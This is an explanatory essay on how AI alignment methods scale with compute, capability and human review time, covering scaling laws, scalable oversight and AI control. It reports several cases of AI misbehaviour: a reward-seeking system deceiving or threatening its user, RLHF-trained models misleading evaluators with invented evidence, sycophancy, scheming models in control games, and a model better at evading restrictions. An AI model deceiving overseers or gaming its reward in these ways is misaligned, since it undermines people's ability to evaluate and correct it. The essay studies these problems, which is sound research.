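# What it means for an AI alignment method to scale

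## Alignment methods and the resources they use

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. An alignment method is any procedure that serves this aim by shaping or checking a system's behaviour. The supervised model is the system being shaped or checked, now usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The overseer is whoever or whatever evaluates that model, which can be a person, another model, or a person and a model working together.

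Every alignment method uses some mix of computing power, human time and the abilities of the models involved. These resources grow at very different speeds, so researchers ask whether a method "scales". They may mean that it improves with more computing power, that it keeps working as the supervised model becomes more capable, or that it needs no more human labour as models do more work. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI set out to learn how its techniques scale and where they break, and conceded that nobody knew of a solution that would scale indefinitely.

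### Four families of method

Feedback-based training starts from people's opinions of a model's answers. For example, a chatbot writes two versions of a resignation letter, a person picks the better one, and training makes letters of that kind more likely. In the usual form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to imitate such choices and then scores new answers in place of the person. OpenAI reported that training InstructGPT, an early case, took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback, equivalent to ten people working full time for a year. This produced a model whose answers people preferred to those of a pretrained model a hundred times larger.

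An oversight protocol is a procedure that helps an overseer judge work that would be hard to judge unaided. Someone checking a summary of a long report might first ask a model to list the summary's weak points. When OpenAI tried this, people found 50% more flaws on average with the model's critical comments. Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's alignment team, called such techniques "scalable oversight" in a 2023 interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. These techniques use compute to make each hour of human work more productive, but the assisting model introduces errors of its own. OpenAI warned that an assistant's subtle biases could grow in the process.

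Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. A neural network computes an answer through many layers of arithmetic, and researchers try to work out what the intermediate numbers represent. For example, when a customer asks an airline's chatbot whether a ticket is refundable, a researcher might check those numbers for a pattern that tends to accompany false statements, and so learn something the wording of the reply does not reveal. This work takes compute to find candidate patterns and, at least traditionally, skilled people to interpret them.

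In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train the model on them. For example, a tester might find that a chatbot refuses to explain how to break into a neighbour's house but will explain it when asked for a scene in a play. The developer then adds that conversation to the training data, with the answer replaced by a refusal. Either people or other models can search for these inputs, and that choice largely determines whether the method uses human hours or compute.

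### Compute in training and compute at answering time

Developers build a language model in stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) regards this stage as the source of the model's intelligence and most other techniques as ways of harnessing it. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and training adjusts it so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a model of people's preferences, as in RLHF.

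All of this is training compute, which a developer spends before anyone uses the model. Answering-time compute is what the model uses each time it responds. Reasoning models use a lot of it because they write out a long chain of thought, the text in which they work towards an answer. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The comparison does not isolate the effect of longer answers, since reasoning models also get more reinforcement learning, but it suggests why developers now spend heavily on both.

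Alignment methods differ in the same way. A developer who trains a model to score answers does that training once, but one who has a second model read and criticise every answer has to run it each time, so the compute needed grows with the amount of work being supervised.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's performance to the resources that went into it. The usual measure of performance is the pretraining loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

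$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. One that gave each a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the basic form of the law:

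$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$C$ can be compute, model size or data. $L_{\infty}$ is the floor that the loss cannot go below, $A$ is a constant, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as $C$ grows. This is a power law, so a tenfold rise in $C$ cuts the part of the loss above the floor by the same fraction, whatever the starting value of $C$.

The best-known early measurements come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They fitted a version without a floor and found, for training compute put to its best use,

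$$L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

with $C$ in petaflop-days, a unit of about $8.64\times10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.050}$, or about 0.89, which is a fall of 11%. By this formula a model trained with 0.01 petaflop-days has a loss of 3.35. With 0.1 petaflop-days the loss is 2.98, and with a full petaflop-day it is 2.66. Each step costs ten times as much as the one before and buys a slightly smaller improvement. To halve the loss, a developer would need $2^{20}$ times the compute, roughly a million times.

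According to Kaplan and colleagues, the scaling law for any one resource holds only while the others are not the bottleneck. If a developer enlarges the model but not the dataset, returns diminish. They estimate that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid a penalty. An alignment method that uses both compute and human judgments could stall in a similar way if the supply of judgments stays fixed, but this is only an analogy and has to be checked for each method.

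The numbers deserve some caution because they depend on the dataset and on how the text is cut into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues also noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Their largest models had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5\times10^{26}$ operations, or nearly six million petaflop-days, and a curve fitted in 2020 should not be used to predict the loss of a run that size. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly treats a scaling law as a local description of one experimental regime.

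The pace of improvement can change sharply. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined losses that OpenAI had published for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Extending the earlier trend by a year would have greatly underestimated the improvement. Their chart plots loss against release date, so it does not contradict any law about compute. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

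Loss is also a poor guide to which abilities will appear. The Free Press Journal reports that, on OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 could make productive use of a chain of thought at about 0.91. Below 0.8, about a fifth lower than GPT-3.5's loss, the company saw what it calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki said it was not obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels, and he expects more between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Overseers have to deal with such abilities but can't easily predict them from a smooth loss curve.

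### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge, and by a large margin. He attributed this to the exponentially falling cost of computation, which makes vastly more of it available within slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Researchers tend to work as if the compute available to them were constant, in which case building in expert knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve performance.

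Sutton's main example is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode a human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Each time, Sutton says, the built-in knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researchers who had added it, but then it stopped helping and even hindered further progress. He names search and learning as two techniques that seem to scale without limit. They correspond loosely to the two uses of compute described above, since a chess program searches while choosing its move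 and learns beforehand.

Sutton's essay is about making systems more capable and does not discuss alignment, but it is natural to apply its lesson there. Chess programs built on human knowledge lost to programs that relied on more computation, because compute keeps getting cheaper relative to researchers' time. Alignment methods that depend on researchers writing rules or inspecting a network piece by piece may lose out for the same reason.

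The difficulty with this extension is that success was easier to recognise in Sutton's cases than it often is in alignment. The rules of chess determine who won, and an engineer can compare a transcript with the words someone spoke. Search and learning need a target of this sort, but often the only test of whether a model's advice is honest or its plan safe is somebody's judgment. Extra compute does not correct a faulty target. The lesson is therefore a reason to prefer alignment methods that can use more compute, but it does not explain where the standard of success comes from.

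### Growth in compute, capability and people

Sutton's premise that much more compute will keep becoming available has held up well. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of fourfold to sixfold), or roughly 10,000-fold in total. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. This slower growth may matter more for oversight, because chips limit how much output deployed models can produce, and so how much there is to check.

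Capability is harder to measure. METR, a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of programming task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives this figure as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a 180-fold rise in three years. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is very noisy, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, but even the lower end is 75 times the figure for GPT-4. The tasks are also tidy and self-contained, with checkable results, unlike much office work.

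Growth in AI capability can speed up without a matching speedup in compute growth. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic and found that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that AI's own contribution to research might account for most of the difference. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

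The number of people who could oversee AI systems grows far more slowly than this. By informal counts, about 600 people worked full-time in technical AI safety in 2025, and that number was growing by about 21% a year. The count is a rough stand-in because it covers research staff and leaves out the many people whom companies hire to rate answers, but the gap in growth rates is too wide for that to matter much. Over five years, growth of 21% a year multiplies a workforce by 2.6, while fivefold annual growth multiplies training compute by more than 3,000. If the 20,000 hours of feedback behind InstructGPT had to grow as fast as training compute, they would become 62.5 million hours after five years, or a year of full-time work for about 31,000 people. Leike made the same contrast when he told Filan why he wanted AI systems to do alignment research. To have more of them, he said, "all you need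 to do is buy more GPUs" (the chips that run the models), whereas hiring more humans "doesn't scale that well".

Companies of this size could conceivably hire on that scale, at least for simple judgments. Finding people who can judge the hardest work would be harder. In 2022, OpenAI gave finding all the flaws in a large codebase or a scientific paper as examples of tasks that would be much harder for humans to evaluate.

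## Three senses of "scales"

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to write changes to its payment software. A second model reviews every change, and an engineer reads the ones it flags. If the bank's managers ask whether this arrangement scales, they could be asking whether the second model would catch more faults if it spent longer on each review, whether the reviews will still work when a more capable model writes the code, or whether the bank will have to hire more engineers when the model writes ten times as much code. The arrangement could scale in one of these senses but not in the others.

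### Definitions

Let the error $E$ be the share of the supervised model's outputs that contain a serious fault which the alignment method neither prevents nor catches. For the bank, this is the share of code changes that reach the payment system with such a fault. It depends on three quantities:

$$E = E(C, K, H)$$

$C$ is the compute the method uses, $K$ is the capability of the supervised model, and $H$ is the human hours the method uses. This notation is not standard and does not come from the works below, although *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) similarly treats the chance of successful oversight as a function of the capabilities of the overseer and the model it oversees.

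A method scales with compute if its error keeps falling as $C$ rises while $K$ and $H$ stay the same:

$$E(C', K, H) < E(C, K, H) \quad \text{whenever } C' > C$$

This makes it a compute-scaling method. The bank's review would qualify if twenty readings of each change caught more faults than ten, and forty caught more than twenty.

A method scales with capability if its error stays level or falls as the supervised model improves, while $C$ and $H$ stay the same:

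$$E(C, K', H) \le E(C, K, H) \quad \text{whenever } K' > K$$

This makes it a capability-scaling method. The bank's review would fail this test if better programmers made subtler mistakes and the same reviewer missed more of them.

The labour sense also depends on the amount of work $W$ that the supervised model does. Let $H_{\varepsilon}(W)$ be the fewest human hours that keep the error at or below a chosen level $\varepsilon$ when the model produces $W$ outputs. Compute can grow with $W$, since each output may need its own automated check, but $K$ stays fixed. A method scales in the labour sense if $H_{\varepsilon}(W)$ stays flat as $W$ grows, and is labour-bounded if the hours have to rise with the outputs. Some cases fall in between. If the bank needed twice as many engineers for ten times as much code, it would still run out of engineers, but later.

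### A method that scales with compute and loses ground

Each definition varies one quantity and holds the others constant. Outside an experiment, the quantities change together, because a new generation of models is more capable, does more work and arrives when compute is cheaper.

Suppose the bank's review leaves an error of 10%. The bank spends ten times as much compute on reviewing, which halves the error to 5%. Then it switches to the next generation of the model that writes the code. The new model's faults are harder to spot, which multiplies the error by 2.5, to 12.5%. The review scales with compute, but more faults now get through than at the start.

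These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic generalises. If the compute for the method grows by a factor $r$ and the new generation multiplies the error by $g$, then

$$E_{\text{new}} = E_{\text{old}} \cdot g \cdot r^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \log_{10} 2 \approx 0.30$$

$\alpha$ comes from the assumption that each tenfold rise in compute halves the error. The method keeps pace only if $r^{\alpha}$ is at least as large as $g$. With $g = 2.5$, the bank would need about 21 times as much compute for each new generation. If its reviewing compute grew fivefold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for training compute, that increase would take 1.9 years. The review would keep pace if new generations came every two years but fall behind if they came every year. With a smaller $g$ of 1.5, tenfold compute would leave an error of 7.5%, and the review would more than keep pace.

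A chart of error against compute for a single supervised model gives $\alpha$ but no information about $g$. To find $g$, researchers have to run the same method with the same budget on models of different capability.

### Scalable oversight, from limited time to limited ability

The best-known use of the word is in "scalable oversight", a phrase whose meaning has shifted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used it for a shortage of human time. In its example, the developer of an office-cleaning robot would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the developer relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot may learn to hide the mess under a rug. The aim was to find better ways to use a "limited oversight budget".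 One proposed experiment was to show a learning system its reward on a random 10% of attempts and see whether it still learned nearly as fast. This is the labour sense of "scales", because the user can recognise a clean office and lacks only the time to inspect it.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the capability sense. It defines the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Its example is people with no medical training who must get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a textbook. Extra hours would help these people much less than they would help the owner of the office, because people without training can't reliably tell a sound treatment from an outdated one. The paper's experiment also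 shows that volume was not the concern, since it used only 100 questions per task and put quality ahead of quantity.

Bowman and colleagues nevertheless cite the 2016 paper for the idea of supervision that stays effective beyond human-level performance, as do later papers including *The Oversight Game* (2025) and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). A survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), uses one term for both the difficulty that people's time is expensive and the difficulty that some behaviour is hard to evaluate at all. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that scalable oversight starts as a matter of data efficiency and human effort but becomes a matter of safety with artificial general intelligence (AGI), because at some point people will be unable to tell whether the system is deceiving them.

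That account is right about where the danger grows, but the shortage of time remains as models become more capable, because they also produce more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) sets the definitions of 2016 and 2022 side by side and reports no known literature on how people could keep up with very large amounts of AI work, such as when AI systems write the code and run the experiments in a research project. Many papers study models that stand in for human judges, but this claim concerns people who have to understand the output themselves. If that claim is correct, researchers have neglected part of the problem that the phrase first described.

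*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, helps tell the two apart. It reported in late 2025 that some records of models' work had become long enough for an AI assistant to be a real help in reading them. The records were long because the models were doing a lot, and a person could still have checked any part of the work. When a model does something too complex for its overseers to understand, they lose access to the ground truth, a correct answer they can know independently of their own opinion. A company can make up for a shortage of reading time with more staff or better summaries, but these don't restore the ground truth.

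### Christiano and OpenAI on growing capability

Paul Christiano, one of the authors of *Concrete Problems*, used "scalable" in the capability sense in his own early writing. His blog post *Scalable AI control* asks for techniques that keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable. In *A possible stance for AI control research* he contrasts them with approaches that grow "increasingly unstable or unwieldy as AI improves". ("AI control" was his name at the time for getting AI systems to do what people want. The phrase now usually has a narrower meaning, which comes up below.)

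Christiano recognised that AI does not advance along a single scale of capability, although the definition uses a single letter, $K$. A method can therefore only be scalable with respect to a particular kind of progress. He suggested starting with foreseeable kinds, such as faster computers and better optimisation. For reinforcement learning, one can imagine the extreme case, a system that always picks the output with the highest reward, and ask whether the method still works or had depended on the system failing to maximise reward.

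He gives two examples of methods that fail. In one, a user holds a button that rewards the system for doing tasks well. A system that plans parties better than the user will learn to produce plans that look good to the user but may not make good parties. It also has an incentive to deceive or threaten the user into pressing the button. In the other, a car learns to drive by copying an expert. A human takes hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, so the car learns the same delay, however powerful its learning system is.

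The copying car doesn't fit the definition above well. It need not become more dangerous as AI improves, so its error could stay level. It fails because it falls behind what other systems can do, which will tempt developers to use those instead. Christiano (2017), in slides also titled *Scalable AI control*, therefore asks for an aligned version of an AI system that is nearly as efficient as the ordinary version and stays so as the ingredients improve. To count as scaling with capability, then, a method shouldn't keep its error low by holding the model back.

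He also allows a scalable method to need some extra work. He would accept a technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy, or one that took a constant amount of work to adapt to each new setting. He objects to techniques that rely on insights nobody has had yet, or that need a large amount of work relative to all AI research. This sensibly relaxes the formal definition, which allows no growth in $C$ or $H$.

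OpenAI states a more demanding goal. *How we think about safety and alignment* lists "Methods that scale" as a principle, which means seeking safety methods that "become more effective as models become more capable". A method that only stayed equally effective would not meet this goal. OpenAI's examples are AI-written critiques that help people notice flaws, the use of GPT-4 in content moderation, and the use of the reasoning model o1 to improve its own alignment. These examples show that developers can use a more capable model for safety work, but not that the error falls from one model generation to the next. OpenAI says that the hope of using greater intelligence to align superintelligence is "not yet proven".

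The same document also says that OpenAI is exploring ways to improve alignment directly by spending compute. One is to keep the training signal, such as a reward model, strong enough relative to the model being trained. In terms of the bank's review, that means raising $C$ fast enough to offset the rise in $K$.

### The Sweet Lesson

Jesse Hoogland's essay *The Sweet Lesson* makes scaling with compute the central requirement for solutions to AI safety. He presents this as a corollary of Sutton's bitter lesson, which the title plays on. He lists six research directions that aim to meet the requirement. For each, he says what additional compute should improve and asks what the procedure would arrive at if it had as much compute as it could use.

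| Direction | What more compute should buy | What to find out about the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative alignment: the model reasons about written safety rules before answering | Safer answers from longer reasoning | Whether the model absorbs the rules or learns cheap shortcuts |
| AI control: safeguards designed to hold even if the model works against its developers | Better estimates, from longer games between attackers and defenders, of how likely a scheming model is to succeed | Where the game settles, and whether that outcome is favourable |
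| Debate: two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge | More confidence that the process rewards honesty | Whether training reaches the outcome that theory predicts |
| Scientist AI: Yoshua Bengio's proposed guardrail, which estimates the probability of catastrophe | More reliable estimates | Whether the estimates converge to well-defined probabilities |
| Anthropic-style interpretability: sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of more readable features | Features that account for more of that activity, the most important first | Which behaviour the features leave unexplained |
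| ARC-style interpretability: the Alignment Research Center's search for explanations of a model's behaviour | A fuller explanation, the most important parts first | Whether the search really does find the most informative parts first |

Hoogland requires that the ideal limits of these procedures be safe. He takes a division of labour from a talk by Irving, one of the originators of debate. Theorists work out what a procedure leads to when compute and data are plentiful, and experimenters check whether the theory's conditions hold in practice, such as whether learning has converged. Hoogland thinks theorists now know roughly what kinds of system AGI might consist of, so they can study the protocols that developers actually use. Earlier theorists had to start from a list of properties an ideal agent ought to have.

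The six directions aim to scale with compute, though Hoogland does not claim that they all do. They also improve different things. Lowering a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error means it reproduces more of a model's internal activity, but this does not by itself reduce the share of harmful outputs. The control game gives a better estimate of a risk, but a developer still has to act on that estimate. For most rows of the table, then, turning the improvement from compute into a lower error $E$ takes a further step, which may not scale.

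One reader commented that this was surely why people called it "scalable alignment", and wondered what was new. But the phrase was already in use for the capability sense. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, for example, defines scalable alignment as aligning superhuman systems. The same distinction appears in the reply to the comment. "Scalable" in "scalable oversight" refers to extending human-level oversight to systems beyond human level, which need not mean a reliable way of turning compute into alignment. Techniques such as debate often do improve with compute, according to the reply, but researchers had left this as an unstated wish rather than a requirement.

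Even "scales with compute" can be ambiguous. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Brown (2025) presented his colleague McAleer's view that aligning superintelligence will take techniques that scale with the compute used in reinforcement learning, because deception becomes more worrying as that compute grows. That compute also makes the supervised model more capable. McAleer proposes, among other things, training agents against each other, with some attempting deception and others detecting it. A larger budget strengthens both sides, raising $C$ and $K$ together, so the method could work better or worse as the budget grows.

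### Improving and converging on the right answer

Hoogland's insistence on the limit matters because a method can improve for a long time while heading for the wrong place. Take an error with a floor, in the same form as the scaling laws for loss:

$$E(C) = E_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Suppose the error starts at 10%, the floor $E_{\infty}$ is 4%, and each tenfold rise in compute halves the part above the floor. The error falls to 7%, then 5.5%, then 4.75%. No amount of compute will bring it to 3%, although the first drop could easily be mistaken for the start of a fall towards zero.

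A floor of this kind can come from the objective itself. Amodei and colleagues point out that maximising a wrongly specified objective leads to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Bengio, by contrast, claims that Scientist AI converges to the correct prediction as compute grows. If this holds, it is a much stronger guarantee than steady improvement.

It is also hard to verify. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists two basic tasks for any scalable oversight proposal: identifying a suitable target and verifying that the method approximates it. People need such a method for exactly the tasks they struggle to evaluate, so they can't compare its output with the right answer. The paper points out that when a system trained this way appears to misbehave, its overseer therefore has to decide whether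 the system has gone wrong or has seen something the overseer missed.

### Error rates and stakes

A falling error rate does not guarantee a falling risk. If $N$ is the number of outputs and $S$ is the average harm from an uncaught fault, the expected harm is

$$R = N \cdot E \cdot S$$

Suppose a model's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, but people now trust it with work where each mistake does four times as much harm. The expected harm per output doubles. If the model also produces ten times as many outputs, the total expected harm rises twentyfold.

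Anthropic reported something similar in April 2026. Its *Alignment Risk Update* describes Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, and says that its monitoring had improved since the previous model. Anthropic still judged the overall risk, though very low, to be higher than for earlier models, because Mythos Preview was more capable, worked more autonomously and was better at getting around restrictions. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company's system card compares the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice would. This makes sense if seasoned guides lead more difficult climbs.

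Anthropic reached this conclusion by judgment rather than from a formula, so it is evidence that the two measures can move in opposite directions, but not of how far. The capability sense, as defined above, is therefore a weak requirement, because harm will still grow if a method's error stays level while $N$ and $S$ keep rising.

### Methods that scale and problems that scale removes

Sometimes the error falls with capability because the problem would shrink even without the method. Let $E_0(K)$ be the error with no alignment method at all. If $E_0$ falls from 10% to 2% between two generations, and the error with the method falls from 8% to 1.9%, the method passes the capability test. But its contribution has shrunk from 2 percentage points to 0.1, and the developer could soon drop it. Conversely, if $E_0$ rises from 10% to 30% while the error with the method rises from 8% to 9%, the method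 fails the test even though its contribution has grown from 2 percentage points to 21.

Christiano guessed that, for the field as a whole, the policy of doing nothing would scale, because by the time people are good at building AI systems that do anything, they will be good at building ones that do what they want. He still thought the work was worthwhile, partly as a hedge. He compared himself to someone designing safety features at a car company, who would get nowhere by reasoning that the finished car will obviously have all sensible precautions built in. Researchers similarly have to imagine AI development going less well to find out what would make it safe in those cases.

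Hoogland distinguishes his claim from a related one in *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues. He reads that paper as advising safety researchers to choose problems that scaling does not already solve, while his own essay is about what the solutions should look like. A researcher can follow both by choosing a problem that more capable models still have and looking for a solution that improves with compute.

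Identifying those problems is harder. *Safetywashing* collects intuitive arguments on both sides about scalable oversight and labels them all dubious. One is that getting superhuman systems to do what people want is simply a late stage of making them capable. Another is that without scalable oversight, nobody could make sure that such systems weren't writing subtly malicious code. The paper instead measures how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability. The corresponding test for a particular method is to run each generation of models with and without it and see whether the difference grows or shrinks.

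## Human labour and attention as a limit

The bank's engineers in the earlier example can miss a fault because they don't have time to read the change properly (a limit of quantity) or because they couldn't recognise the fault however long they looked (a limit of competence). Hiring more engineers with the same training provides more time for review but may do nothing about a limit of competence.

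### How much a fixed team can read

Suppose ten engineers each spend 30 hours a week on review and need half an hour for each change. Together they can read $M = 600$ changes a week. If the model writes $W$ changes, the share they review is

$$c = \min\left(1, \frac{M}{W}\right)$$

| Changes a week | Share reviewed | Changes nobody reads | Faults among them, if 2% of changes are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
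| 600 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 6,000 | 10% | 5,400 | 108 |
| 60,000 | 1% | 59,400 | 1,188 |
| 600,000 | 0.1% | 599,400 | 11,988 |

To read all 6,000 changes, the engineers would have to get through each one in three minutes instead of thirty.

Reviewers who can read only 600 of a model's changes can still estimate how often it goes wrong. If 2% of the changes are faulty and the reviewers pick their 600 at random, they will find about 12 faults. The standard error of their estimate will be about 0.6 percentage points whether the model wrote 60,000 changes or 600,000. But the estimate doesn't fix the faults in changes that nobody read, and it is little use for rare faults. If one change in 10,000 is disastrous, 600,000 changes will contain about 60 disastrous ones, and a random sample of 600 has only a 6% chance of including any of them.

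AI companies already work at volumes far beyond this example. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month. Anthropic has more than 3,500 staff, according to Inc. Russia. If 3,500 people had spent all their working hours that month on screening, they would have had about two seconds for each decision, so software must do nearly all the screening.

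Reading the agents' output is also a burden. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents waiting for a person cause 80% of the delays in sessions with Claude.

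If human review takes up a tenth of a project and can't be shortened, the project can never go more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI agents do the rest. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A company in that position is under pressure to review less, because doing so can speed up its work a lot. Most employers are probably further from this point, since Anthropic uses AI unusually heavily.

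### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They took 250 questions for each task and collected outputs from before and after RLHF.

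The reading task had 35 hired evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. None of the evaluators knew which version of the model had produced an output.

The reading task had two variants, one with a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one with a reward model trained on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on a few simple tests.

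| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. The evaluators were no less careful, spending slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, and its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

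Later work has cast doubt on why this happened. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and report that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passage. The model being trained saw only the passage's opening, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore reward arguments that sounded right but had little way to reward correct answers. When the researchers gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

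They retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human part of the study. The evaluators were fooled, but the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF would have produced a model that fooled them. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. In a related failure in April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user said they felt like a god and a prophet, and the model answered, "That's incredibly powerful."

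The study by Wen and colleagues also can't separate the effect of people's competence from the effect of the amount of time they had. The correct answers to the reading questions came from people who worked without a time limit, so people could tell right answers from wrong ones when they had enough time.

### More time and more people

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people much more time. They paid 106 freelancers to each answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants saw an answer and argument from GPT-4. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right 75% of the time. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI. Half also had a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4.

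Participants with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave, so roughly 1,700 hours of research did not improve their accuracy over doing that. On average, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in a second wave of the study that paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

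Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is very small, but the spread in scores suggests that choosing the right reviewer can matter more than adding hours.

In a separate experiment, 192 people questioned a model in conversation. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still short of the model's 75%. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had beaten the model alone. They suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't,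 a strategy that would help less as models come to know more.

These participants were laypeople, and the researchers had experts who could verify the answers. A company facing the same questions could hire a lawyer or a surgeon. Hiring experts stops working when models surpass them too. Leike thinks this has not happened yet, and he says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode".

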